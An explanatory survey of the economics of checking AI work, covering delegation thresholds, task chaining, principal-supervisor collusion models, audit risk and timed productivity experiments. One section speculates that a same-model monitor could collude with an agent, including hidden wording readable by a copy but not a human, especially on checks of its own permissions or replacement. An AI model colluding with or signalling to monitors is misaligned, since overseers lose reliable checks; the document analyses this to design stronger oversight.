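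If the AI's success rate then rises to 70%, she loses only 0.7 units in expected success by delegating, so she hands everything over unchecked. The employer loses 1.3 units in expected success but saves 0.3 in effort, leaving it 1 unit worse off with the better AI. On these numbers, any AI with a success rate between about 68% and 74% leaves the employer worse off than with no AI. Above that range, the AI is accurate enough to make up for the missing checks.

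The harm in this example arises because the worker has less at stake than her employer, not because anyone is lazy or mistaken about the AI. Benchmark success rates can lead workers to overestimate the AI, and they then delegate even more, which increases the harm. Paying workers to check the AI's work reduces the harm where employers can observe the checking. Lower repair costs make verified delegation more attractive but leave the three regimes in place, so this part of the model depends much less on repair costs than the time-only threshold does.

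Huang and colleagues use records of one clinician reading chest X-rays to show how the model's values could be estimated from real data. A reading counted as a success only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. Over 38 cases, the clinician working alone succeeded 44.7% of the time, the AI alone 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's output 39.5%. With the AI's output, the clinician took about a third less time per case. From these figures, they infer that checking took 62% as long as an unaided reading and that the clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's errors. Under the model, this clinician falls in the manual regime. The time-only rule gives the same result, because with a checking overhead of 62%, delegation saves time only if the AI succeeds more than 62% of the time, and it succeeded 36.8% of the time.

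But with 38 cases, these percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 successes, so the estimated detection rate rests on a one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician with the AI. The calculation also treats reading an X-ray with AI advice as delegating the reading and then checking it, though the clinician may have worked differently. Huang and colleagues call the exercise an illustration of the model, not a validation.

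The model covers one worker and one task at a time. In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues list learning and deskilling among the things it leaves out. A worker who delegates for years may get better or worse at checking, but α stays constant in the model.

### One check for several steps

The bookkeeper's reconciliation is a series of steps, and she can choose which ones to check. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to carry out a step. In a manual step, a person does the work without AI. In an augmented step, the AI does the work and a person checks the output. In an automated step, the AI's output goes straight into its next step unchecked.

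A chain is a run of automated steps that ends in an augmented one. The person checks only the final output and has the AI redo the whole chain until it is right. The expected time spent is therefore the time needed to prompt and check the last step once, divided by the probability that the AI gets every step right. A longer chain is more likely to fail, but each attempt takes no longer to check.

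Their numerical example has three steps, which could be parts of the bookkeeper's job, with times in minutes.

| Step | By hand | Prompting and checking one AI attempt | AI success rate | Cheapest way to do this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather delivery notes and payments | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand: 25 |
| Judge which discrepancies matter | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand: 6 |
| Write the summary | 8 | 4 | 90% | With AI: 4.4 |

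Choosing the fastest method for each step separately takes 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three steps, each attempt takes her 4 minutes to prompt and check. The AI gets everything right only about 26% of the time, so she needs 3.9 attempts on average, or 15.6 minutes. She hands over the middle step even though she is much better at it than the AI, because keeping it would break the chain and leave her with the 25-minute step as well.

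The time-only rule explains why a 26% success rate is enough. The three steps take 39 minutes by hand and the overhead is 4 minutes, so the threshold is about 10%. Adding steps to a chain increases H without increasing R.

This result holds only if the check never fails. If the bookkeeper reads only the summary, she may well miss a wrong match made two steps earlier. If she notices 80% of failed attempts and retries until one looks right, she finishes in about 10 minutes, but 37% of the results she accepts are wrong. Even if she notices 95%, 13% are wrong. Each retry is another chance for her to accept a wrong result, so a chain with a low success rate is suitable only when mistakes do little harm or the final output reliably exposes them.

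If the fixed time for checking the whole chain were more than about nine minutes per attempt, the chain would be slower than choosing the best method for each step. Demirer and colleagues point out that chaining can still save time when checking time grows with the chain's length, as long as each added step adds less checking time than the step would take to do on its own. Whether it does depends on the work. A program's final test can check many earlier steps at once, but a tidy financial summary often doesn't show whether the steps behind it were done correctly.

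The order of the steps also affects whether delegation is worthwhile. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that suit AI and two that don't. When the two kinds alternate, doing everything by hand has the lowest cost, 28. When the two suitable steps are adjacent, the AI can do both under one check, and the total falls to about 24.2. As the AI improves, firms may see little benefit until it becomes worthwhile to have it do a longer chain of steps under one check, and then the benefit jumps.

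They test the theory on two collections of workflows. For the first, they had a language model put in order the tasks listed in O*NET, a US database of occupations and their tasks. The second is a catalogue of business processes that practitioners had already put in order. They use data from conversations with Anthropic's Claude to identify which steps people use AI for.

As the theory predicts, steps done with AI tend to be next to each other. The average run is 1.45 steps in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than random arrangement would produce. A task is also 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before or after it is, or 4 to 6 points after adjusting for the type of occupation or task. After these adjustments, whether a task two places away is done with AI makes little or no difference.

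The third prediction is that people use less AI in workflows where the suitable steps are scattered. This holds in only one of the two collections, the business processes, with no detectable effect in O*NET. Demirer and colleagues plausibly suggest that the language model's ordering may be too imprecise to reveal one.

They describe all these findings as associations, not causal effects. The data also contain no record of checking, so they can't confirm that AI use clusters because one check can cover several steps. It may cluster because neighbouring tasks use the same documents or software. Runs average 1.45 steps, which means most consist of a single step, so few workers seem to be making the savings that chains could offer.

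### Cheap machines and slow checkers

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the comparison to the whole economy. In its model, the cost of automating a task is the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it falls as these grow. The cost of verifying the result is the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the result is right, divided by the checker's experience. That time can range from milliseconds for some programming errors to years for a venture capital investment.

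A firm automates a task when automation costs less than a human worker. It can afford to verify the result when a check costs less than the most it is willing to pay for one. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Adding up invoice totals |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A ten-year sales forecast |
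| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing an antique clock |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing a business partner |

As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom half of the table to the top. If verification doesn't get cheaper as well, many of them end up in the runaway risk zone.

Firms may still deploy AI there because they don't bear the whole loss when it goes wrong. In the bookkeeper's case, when L is $5,000, a $15 review prevents about $196 in expected losses, net of the time she spends redoing work. If her firm bore only 5% of the loss and its customers and suppliers bore the rest, the review would be worth about $7.50 to the firm, so skipping it would be more profitable. The same is true at any share below about 9%. Counting everyone's losses, though, unreviewed delegation costs $255 per job, compared with $74 with review and $110 by hand.

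Huang and colleagues find the same conflict between a worker and her employer. Catalini and colleagues find it between a firm and everyone else, and they recommend liability rules and compulsory insurance to make firms pay for more of the damage. This works in the arithmetic above, because a firm that bears the full $5,000 will choose to review. But the loss must be traceable to the firm that caused it, and tracing is hardest for errors that emerge slowly, which worry Catalini and colleagues most.

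They also expect verification to become more expensive because of what they call the missing junior loop. People become good checkers by doing routine work, so fewer people gain that experience when agents take the work over. In their basic equation, the loss of experience raises the cost of every check unless people practise in some other way, such as on simulated cases.

The prediction depends on learning by doing and on wages. An extension of the model assumes that an expert's pay rises faster than her checking speed, so a more experienced checker costs more per check, and a loss of experience lowers the verification cost in the equation. Lost experience therefore makes checking more expensive only if pay doesn't outpace checking speed. The paper has no data on wages or checking speeds that could show whether this condition holds.

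Its other main assumption is that human checking remains slow. This is partly true by definition, because Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as execution once a machine takes it over, as with an automatic test of a program. They use "verification" only for the checks machines can't yet do. Their model allows better tools to speed up human checking, so the gap between what agents can do and what people can verify needn't widen forever. Using one AI to check another would also lower the measured cost, but they warn that both may miss the same errors.

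They also make verification costs grow with the delay before anyone learns whether the work was right, even if the check itself takes ten minutes, because the checker remains responsible for the outcome all that time. Long-term work therefore looks almost impossible to verify. The bookkeeper's arithmetic already includes that responsibility in L, so adding it to R would count it twice.

If the bookkeeper always spends 5 minutes on instructions and 15 on review, even a perfect agent can only cut her hour of work to 20 minutes. But with $5,000 at stake, she should stop reviewing every batch once the agent's failure rate falls below about 0.4%, and the job then takes her little more than 5 minutes. She would still have to sample some batches to know that the rate had stayed that low.

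## Models of a checker who colludes with the worker or shares its errors

In the bookkeeper's arithmetic, the detection rate d depended only on how carefully she looked, but it can also depend on whose work she is checking. A manager who catches 80% of a stranger's errors may deliberately let a friend's through, and an AI model may be unable to detect an error made by a copy of itself. A firm that measures d on other people's work will then overestimate it and spend too little on further checks.

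### The price of an honest supervisor

Economists began by modelling collusion between people who do each other favours. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), the working paper for a 1986 article, describes a principal who owns a business, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults to the owner, who can see only that the parts have arrived. She would like to pay the worker less when there are more faults. If she can also see every payment among the three of them, she can simply pay the engineer a flat wage, and he has no reason to lie.

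Suppose the worker can secretly reward the engineer. Each fault in the report costs the worker money, and leaving it out costs the engineer nothing, so even a small side payment makes both better off. The engineer reports as few faults as he can get away with, and the owner would do better not to employ him. Tirole expects the side payment will rarely be cash. He cites the sociologist Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting office and the French tobacco monopoly and found that foremen mostly sided with their employees.

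The owner can tie the engineer's pay to something the engineer can't falsify, such as the number of parts customers return. But returns depend partly on luck, so an engineer who dislikes risk will want higher average pay to accept this arrangement.

Her other option is to outbid the worker. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) calculates the cost of doing so. Suppose a contractor knows whether a job is easy and costs him $4,000, or hard and costs him $5,000. The firm can't tell, so it always pays $5,000, and he keeps $1,000 on every easy job. An inspector could prove which jobs are easy, but the contractor would pay him up to $1,000 to keep quiet. The firm therefore has to offer the inspector at least $1,000 for the proof, which uses up the $1,000 it saves on the contractor, and it still has to pay the inspector's wage.

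The firm has to offer this reward to honest inspectors too, because it doesn't know which ones are honest. Kofman and Lawarrée find in *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996) that it can therefore be cheaper to tolerate some collusion. If one of twenty inspectors is corrupt and each visits one easy job, the firm recovers $19,000 without a reward, while offering everyone $1,000 recovers $20,000 but uses all of it to pay the rewards.

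Harsher punishment for the worker is a poor substitute for the reward, because a worker who faces a bigger punishment will offer a bigger bribe. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) make this point in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, which studies shareholders who use auditors to check on a manager. They compare an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may collude, with an external one, who is expensive but never colludes. The best arrangement may be to send the external auditor at random. Suppose an external audit costs $500 and always exposes a cover-up, and an internal auditor caught taking a $1,000 bribe loses a position worth $25,000 to him. Auditing 5% of jobs externally makes the bribe a bad deal for him, at an average cost of $25 a job.

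This works only if somebody can't be corrupted. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) find that an auditor can be useless if his independence is easy enough to compromise, and that even very stiff penalties for fraud don't make him worth hiring.

If every inspector can be bribed, the firm can send two and compare their reports. When the reports differ, it rewards the honest inspector and punishes the liar. The contractor has $1,000 for bribes, or $500 per inspector, so a reward and a penalty each slightly above $500 make honesty the better choice whatever the other inspector does. Both inspectors then tell the truth, so the firm pays no rewards and its only extra cost is the second inspector's wage.

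Sending the second inspector only some of the time saves part of that wage, but it may let the contractor bribe both inspectors. Kofman and Lawarrée show that even an unlimited penalty may not prevent this if inspectors never know whether they came first or second, or if they always know. Nobody gets caught as long as everyone takes the bribe. They solve this by telling the second inspector his position some of the time. An inspector who knows he came second also knows that his colleague took a bribe, and the contractor can't afford to outbid the reward for exposing it. In the $1,000 example, the firm could send a second inspector half the time and inform him in half of those cases. By their formula, a reward of $900 and a penalty above $2,100 would then be enough to prevent the bribery.

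### When worker and monitor are copies

If a firm has one copy of a model prepare payments and another copy approve them, it has a hierarchy like Tirole's but without the incentives. The approving copy gains nothing from a bribe and has no separate career to lose by taking one.

This may make collusion easier. Copies can collude without having to find each other, agree on a price, or trust each other to keep the bargain, as human conspirators must. If training has left the model with an aim of its own, such as getting its work accepted, both copies have that aim, and each can predict the other by considering what it would do itself. Setting them against each other might then fail, because the scheme with two inspectors works only if each cares more about his own reward than about their shared result. An agent could also word its report in a way that a copy would recognise and a human reader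 would not.

One argument against applying this model to AI is that a monitor gains nothing when a wrong payment goes through, whereas the contractor and the inspector collude because they have $1,000 to divide. The monitor can start each run with no memory of preparing the payment, no friendship with the agent, and instructions to find errors. Sharing the agent's weights (the numbers that training produces) doesn't in itself give it a reason to shield the agent. To collude, it would have to notice the fault, expect its silence to achieve something, and count on the agent to behave in a matching way. A firm can make this harder by hiding who did the work and preventing the two from exchanging messages. It can also run the monitor a thousand times on planted errors, which is more testing than a human clerk would tolerate.

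The case against expecting collusion is more convincing for routine payments, because it is hard to name anything that either copy of the model would gain. Collusion is a more serious worry when the check concerns the models themselves, such as whether an agent has exceeded its permissions or whether the firm should replace it. Only experiments can establish how a particular model behaves.

### Collusion, leniency and correlated errors

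A monitor can fail without colluding. Suppose a supplier sends the same $4,800 invoice twice under different invoice numbers, and the agent pays both.

A colluding monitor may recognise the duplicate and approve it on purpose, or it may avoid looking at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor who misreports what he found from one who takes a payment to stop monitoring.

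A monitor that is lenient towards its own work detects that the amounts match but accepts the agent's explanation that there were two deliveries, which it would have flagged if it had come from another source. *Scaling Sameness* (2026), an explainer from the Australian AI research institute Gradient Institute, uses the term "self-preference bias" for a model's tendency to rate its own style of reasoning more favourably.

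With correlated errors, the monitor compares the invoice numbers, as the agent did, finds that they differ, and sees nothing wrong.

Leniency and correlated errors defeat the check without anyone intending it, so most of the economists' remedies don't address them. No reward will get a monitor to report a duplicate invoice that it mistakes for a separate one. Kofman and Lawarrée's two-inspector scheme also fails, because it assumes that every inspector sees the truth perfectly, and the scheme acts only when their reports differ. Two copies with the same blind spot submit the same wrong report. Gradient Institute warns that this can look exactly like two reviewers correctly agreeing.

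### The audit risk model

Auditors have a formula for combining several checks, and it shows where the arithmetic goes wrong. Under PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), a standard from the US audit regulator, audit risk is the risk that an auditor gives the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material error. An appendix to PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, expresses it for a single account as a product:

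AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the audit risk. IR is the inherent risk, which is how prone the account is to material error before any controls. CR is the risk that the company's own controls miss the error. AP is the risk that the auditor's broader checks miss it, such as comparing this year's expenses with last year's. TD is the risk that her tests of individual items miss it.

The auditor decides how much audit risk to accept and solves for TD. If she accepts 5% and sets IR at 100%, CR at 50% and AP at 30%, TD can be as high as 33%, so a fairly small sample is enough. If CR is only 10%, the product of IR, CR and AP is 3%, which is already below her limit, and the PCAOB notes that the detailed test then "may not be necessary".

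Multiplying is correct if each figure is the chance of missing an error that all the earlier checks have missed. PCAOB defines AP and TD this way, although the same appendix calls the risks "independent". The result can be wrong if a figure was measured on all errors instead. Suppose the broader checks miss 30% of all errors but 80% of those that the company's controls miss, because both rely on the same sales forecast. The product is then 8%, which is over the 5% limit, so the auditor should not have skipped the detailed test.

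Critics raised this problem decades ago, and experienced auditors seem to allow for it. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, gave 124 senior auditors and managers eight cases and found that those who rated inherent risk higher also tended to rate control risk higher. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000), they should, because the same controls are more likely to let a material error through at a firm that is more prone to error. *Research Summary 1* also found that auditors based later risk assessments on earlier ones. Neither finding shows that auditors adjust by the right amount, but a firm that just multiplies two error rates makes no adjustment.

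### Ten thousand payments

Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 payments and gets 500 of them (5%) wrong. Each wrong payment that goes uncaught costs the firm $100. A person could review every payment for a total of $10,000 and would catch 90% of the errors the monitor missed.

| | Independent monitor | Same-model monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the agent's errors it misses | 10% | 60% |
| Errors left after the monitor | 50 | 300 |
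| Errors the human review would catch | 45 | 270 |
| Loss the review prevents | $4,500 | $27,000 |
| Net result of paying $10,000 for the review | –$5,500 | +$17,000 |

The firm should drop the human review if it has an independent monitor, but keep it if it has a same-model monitor. It could make the wrong choice in good faith by testing the same-model monitor on errors that its staff have planted. If the monitor misses 10% of these, the firm expects 50 errors to remain and cancels the review. It saves $10,000 but loses $27,000 on errors that the review would have caught, a net loss of $17,000. Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of "false confidence" from using AI to verify AI.

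The human review breaks even when the monitor misses 22% of the agent's errors, leaving about 111. The firm's decision doesn't depend much on exactly how good the reviewer is. If the monitor is the same model as the agent, the review pays for itself as long as the reviewer catches more than a third of the remaining errors. If the monitor is independent, even a perfect reviewer would save only $5,000.

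Adding more copies of the monitor hardly helps. Suppose the same-model monitor misses 60% of 500 errors because it shares a blind spot with the agent. It misses all 278 errors in the blind spot and 10% of the other 222. A second copy with the same blind spot and the same 10% miss rate outside it would reduce the 300 missed errors only to about 280. Multiplying the two 10% miss rates, as if the copies erred independently, would give an estimate of five.

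A blind spot covering just one in seven of the agent's errors is enough to make human review worth its cost.

### What independence costs

With the independent monitor and no human review, escaped errors cost the firm $5,000. With the same-model monitor, the firm pays $10,000 for human review and loses $3,000 on the 30 errors that still escape. The independent monitor is therefore worth up to $8,000 more to this firm than the same-model monitor, or 80 cents a payment.

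**A different model.** Using another developer's model as the monitor is an obvious option because it probably costs far less than 80 cents a payment, but its errors may not be independent of the agent's. Gradient Institute cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The most accurate models had the most strongly correlated errors. The 60% figure is not a miss rate like the one in the table. A monitor whose errors are only partly independent also saves little. If it misses 30% of the agent's errors, 150 remain, the firm still needs the human review, and it saves only $1,500. Most of the savings come after the miss rate falls below 22% and the firm can drop the review. From there, each further percentage point saves $500, compared with $50 before.

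The firm can keep the same model as the monitor but give it **different information**. PCAOB gives the example of an auditor looking for purchases that a company never recorded. Sampling the recorded purchases can't reveal them, however large the sample, but payments made after the end of the year might. Similarly, a monitor can't find an invoice the agent left out if it sees only the agent's summary, but it can if it starts from the bank statement and the supplier's own list of unpaid invoices. Those records have to be connected only once, and the cost per payment is small after that. Hiding the agent's explanation from the monitor costs nothing and removes one cause of leniency. None of this helps if the agent and the monitor draw the same wrong conclusion from the right document. For errors that follow a pattern, a conventional program can do better, for example by flagging any two payments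 of the same amount to the same supplier within a month.

**Rewards for found errors.** A human checker's reward has to match the bribe, as the contractor's case showed, but it can't go much higher. Kofman and Lawarrée point out that if the inspector's reward exceeds what the contractor loses, the two can arrange a finding and share the difference. For an AI monitor, a reward means training or instructing it to flag more, which also produces more false alarms. If it flags an extra 1,000 sound payments and a person spends a dollar's worth of time on each, the firm has to catch ten more errors to break even. That might be worthwhile if the problem is leniency, where the monitor notices something and lets it go. The firm should credit the monitor only for errors that a person confirms, or it will encourage the monitor to invent them.

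**Rotation.** Tirole argues that long relationships help people enforce secret bargains, and sees this as a reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. The drawback is that a newcomer knows less about the work. With AI monitors, the firm has to rotate between models from different developers, as with the stand-in during mandatory leave. This limits how long any one blind spot lasts, but the firm has to test each new monitor before relying on it. Errors from before the change stay hidden unless the new monitor also rechecks some old payments.

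**Random human audits.** Occasional external audits keep human inspectors honest mainly because the inspectors fear being caught. With an AI monitor, audits are useful for measuring how much it misses. At a dollar per payment, it costs $500 to have a person review 500 of the payments the monitor passed. She should find about two errors if the monitor is independent of the agent, and about fourteen if it shares the agent's blind spots. The difference is large enough to decide whether to spend the other $9,500.

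## Experiments that time work done with and without AI

The review times and success rates in the bookkeeper's arithmetic were assumptions, but experiments can replace some of them with measurements. When people do similar tasks with and without AI, their average time without it is H, and their average time with it includes instructions, waiting, review and repair. Comparing the two averages shows whether delegation saved time, without separate measurements of S, R or q.

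### The 2025 trial that found a slowdown

METR ran the best-known experiment of this kind in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers picked 246 real tasks from their own to-do lists, most an hour or two long, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer than the others. The 95% confidence interval was 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026, *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design*).

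Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still mistakenly thought it had cut it by 20%. In METR's screen recordings, they spent less time writing code and looking things up when using AI, and more time prompting, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

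This result is dated because the developers mostly used an assistant built into a code editor, and today's agents are far more capable. But the trial still shows how much an experiment of this size can establish. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reran the analysis on METR's public data and found the same 19% slowdown, which is the typical proportional change per task. Comparing total hours instead gives a 24% slowdown, mainly because times with AI varied more and a few very slow tasks add a lot to a total. With a stricter adjustment for having only 16 developers, the interval around the 19% just includes zero.

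Each developer did each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that the data are consistent with AI having helped on 3% of the tasks or on 82%. A developer therefore can't tell from an average slowdown whether to use AI for the next task.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* assumes that results vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, a repeat of the METR trial could show tasks taking anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, though a slowdown would still be more likely than not.

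### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first one.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

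Both follow-up intervals include zero. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimates a 6% speed-up over the whole sample and 12% on tasks the developers had expected to go much faster with AI. This suggests the developers had some idea of which tasks to delegate, even though the first group badly misjudged its overall gain.

METR calls the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

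Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. AI saves her two hours out of ten, or 20%. If she holds back those four tasks from the experiment because she would hate to do them by hand, the experiment will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but it considers the data only very weak evidence of how much AI's benefit has grown since the first trial.

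Developers' refusal to work without AI shows that they value it, but not that it saves them time. They may just find the work more pleasant with AI, and the first group was sure that AI saved them time even though the measured times didn't confirm it.

Another problem is that task times are hard to measure when developers run agents concurrently. Suppose a developer needs an hour to fix a bug by hand. With an agent, she spends 5 minutes on instructions and 15 on review, and works on something else during the 40 minutes in between. The agent appears to save no time if she reports the whole hour, but two-thirds of it if she reports only the 20 minutes she spent on the bug. With three agents running at once, she could finish three such bugs in an hour and a half, but start-to-finish timing would record each as taking an hour or more. Some developers told METR they found it hard to say how long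 a task had taken, and METR considers its timings unreliable for people who run several agents at once.

METR has since tried other designs. In its November 2026 pilot, everyone worked on the same fixed task, so participants couldn't withhold tasks they didn't want to do, but no group worked without AI.

METR has also compared people and agents by the cost of a result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that contestants worked roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 to improve an already highly optimized version, and they made only small contributions. This measure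 includes the cost of failed attempts for both people and agents, and it doesn't depend on how many agents run at once. But METR describes the human figure as very uncertain, and the comparison leaves out supervision because the agents worked independently.

### GDPval: draft, review and redo

Another approach is to measure the parts of the job separately and calculate the total. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, did this for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks from their own work. Other experts then compared the AI's output with the professional's, without being told which was which.

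The tasks took a professional 404 minutes on average, and the graders needed 109 minutes to assess an output. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce one. In the calculation, an expert asks the AI for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The average time is

4.5 + 109 + (1 − q) × 404 minutes.

This is the time-only rule without the time spent writing instructions. Delegation breaks even when q is 113.5/404, or about 28%. GPT-5's output beat the expert's on 39% of the tasks, which brings the average time to 360 minutes and makes the work 1.12 times as fast. The older GPT-4o's output beat the expert's on only 12.5%, so using it would have made the expert about 15% slower.

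GPT-5 produced its drafts 90 times as fast as the experts worked, and almost all of that advantage disappeared in review and redoing. Higher success rates recover some of it:

| Success rate | Average time per task | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 404 minutes | None |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.12-fold |
| 60% | 275 minutes | 1.47-fold |
| 80% | 194 minutes | 2.1-fold |
| 95% | 134 minutes | 3.0-fold |
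| 100% | 113.5 minutes | 3.6-fold |

No model can exceed the speedup in the last row while an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing every output. Even an instant draft would raise the maximum speedup only to 3.7-fold. Halving the review time instead would lower the break-even success rate to about 15% and raise the maximum speedup to 6.8-fold.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent success rates for five models with public weights on the same 220 tasks. The best model, GLM 5.2, matched or beat the expert on 128 tasks, or 58%. At that success rate, and with the model taking about 23 minutes per task, the average is 301 minutes and the gain is 1.34-fold. This result isn't strictly comparable with GPT-5's, because it counts ties as successes and relies on an AI judge, which agreed with human experts in only 23 of 32 comparisons. The leading closed models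 probably do better than GLM 5.2, but the same ceiling applies to them.

Several of GDPval's assumptions make AI look worse than it is. A draft counts as a success only if it beats the expert's own work, though the job may need only an adequate one. When other experts re-examined a sample of GPT-5's failures, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If the reviewer accepted all the other drafts, the success rate would be about 82% and the gain 2.2-fold. The graders were also seeing each task for the first time and had at least two outputs to compare. A bookkeeper who checks the same reconciliation every month should be faster.

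The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to write the instructions, which has the opposite effect. GDPval's prompts contain all the context the AI needs. GPT-5 saves an average of 44 minutes per task, so an expert who spent 44 minutes writing such a prompt would save no time. Shorter prompts would take less time to write, but GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to less than half their length.

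The calculation also leaves out L. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, or about 1.8% of all tasks. Using GPT-5 saves about $54 per task at the experts' median wages. If reviewers missed one in five of the catastrophic drafts, an average loss of about $15,000 per missed draft would cancel the saving.

### The cost of repairing a failed draft

GDPval assumes that an expert who rejects a draft redoes the task from scratch. Lijo replaces this assumption with a range: GPT-5's gain is 1.12-fold if every failed draft needs a complete redo and 3.56-fold if repair takes no time. GDPval has no measurements of repair that could narrow this range. If repair took half as long as the task, the gain would be 1.7-fold. With complete redos, GPT-5's success rate would have to rise from 39% to about 70% to produce the same gain. Someone deciding whether to delegate may therefore learn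 as much from timing a few repairs as from waiting for a better model.

Zeinali and colleagues recorded how long experts took to do GDPval tasks with AI from start to finish. These experts took about 23% less time on average than experts working alone. The times include setting up, prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting, so they cover the time spent writing instructions, which GDPval's calculation omits. The work done with AI also seems to have been better, because GLM 5.2 matched it only about half as often as it matched unaided work.

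Different people did the assisted and unaided versions, so some of the difference may come from who they were. The assisted group also used Claude through a chat window, where a person stays involved throughout, so the 23% is a better guide to working alongside an AI than to supervising an agent.

Zeinali and colleagues also report that GLM 5.2 working alone saves 1.64 expert hours per task. This figure counts failed work as saving no time, but it doesn't subtract the time an expert needs to discover the failure. Checking would eliminate the saving if it took an average of 98 minutes per task.

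### How much review a success rate can pay for

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analyses, is at least as good as a human professional's. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

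The index doesn't time supervision, but its scores can be used with the time-only rule to calculate how much supervision is worthwhile. If a failed project needs a complete redo, the time for instructions and review, plus the agent's fee converted to hours, can total at most q × H, the agent's success rate times the hours a person would take. For a ten-hour project, that limit was 15 minutes in October 2025 and about an hour and a half in July 2026. With Fable 5.2 it is a little over four hours, or about seven if repairing a failed project takes half as long as doing the whole project.

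GDPval's graders took 27% as long to check a task as it took to do it. If the same were true of freelance projects, delegating to Fable 5.2, the latest model, would save 14% of the time, not counting the time spent writing instructions. Delegating to an earlier model that succeeds on 21% of projects would take 6% longer than doing the work by hand.

Any such review budget depends on the client's standards. Hong found no model that met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. A client that strict would have no review budget unless the failed work was worth repairing.

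Even a sufficient budget doesn't guarantee good results when most of the agent's work is bad. Suppose the reviewer accepts every good project and catches 90% of the bad ones. If the agent succeeds on 41.3% of projects, about one in eight of those she accepts is still bad.

### Faster work with more mistakes

Measuring only time favors people who don't check their work. Lijo therefore wants experimenters to have someone audit the finished work from both groups without knowing which group produced it. They can then divide the time AI saves per task by the extra errors per task. The result is the loss per error at which the extra errors cancel out the time saved.

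Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got it right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and got it right 60% of the time. AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but added about 25 wrong answers per hundred. It therefore saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes, and few consulting errors can be corrected that quickly. By contrast, doctors with GPT-4 in another study he cites took about two minutes longer per case but reasoned better.

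METR's first trial had no audit of this kind. Its closest measure is the time developers spent on fixes after a colleague reviewed their code, which averaged 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 without. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Lijo also models how long a sensible person checks. The longer she looks without finding an error, the less likely it is that one remains, and she stops when another minute of checking is no longer worthwhile. In his example, an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and missing one is as bad as losing 600 minutes. She should stop when the chance of a remaining error falls to about 0.85%. If the AI gets 10% of drafts wrong, she checks each one for about 12 minutes. If it gets 2% wrong, she checks for only about 4 minutes. In both cases, about 0.85% of the drafts go out with an error, so the better AI saves her time without improving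 the accuracy of the finished work. Accuracy improves only when the AI's own error rate drops below 0.85% and she stops checking altogether. To be reasonably sure the rate is that low, she would need to check about 350 drafts in a row without finding an error.

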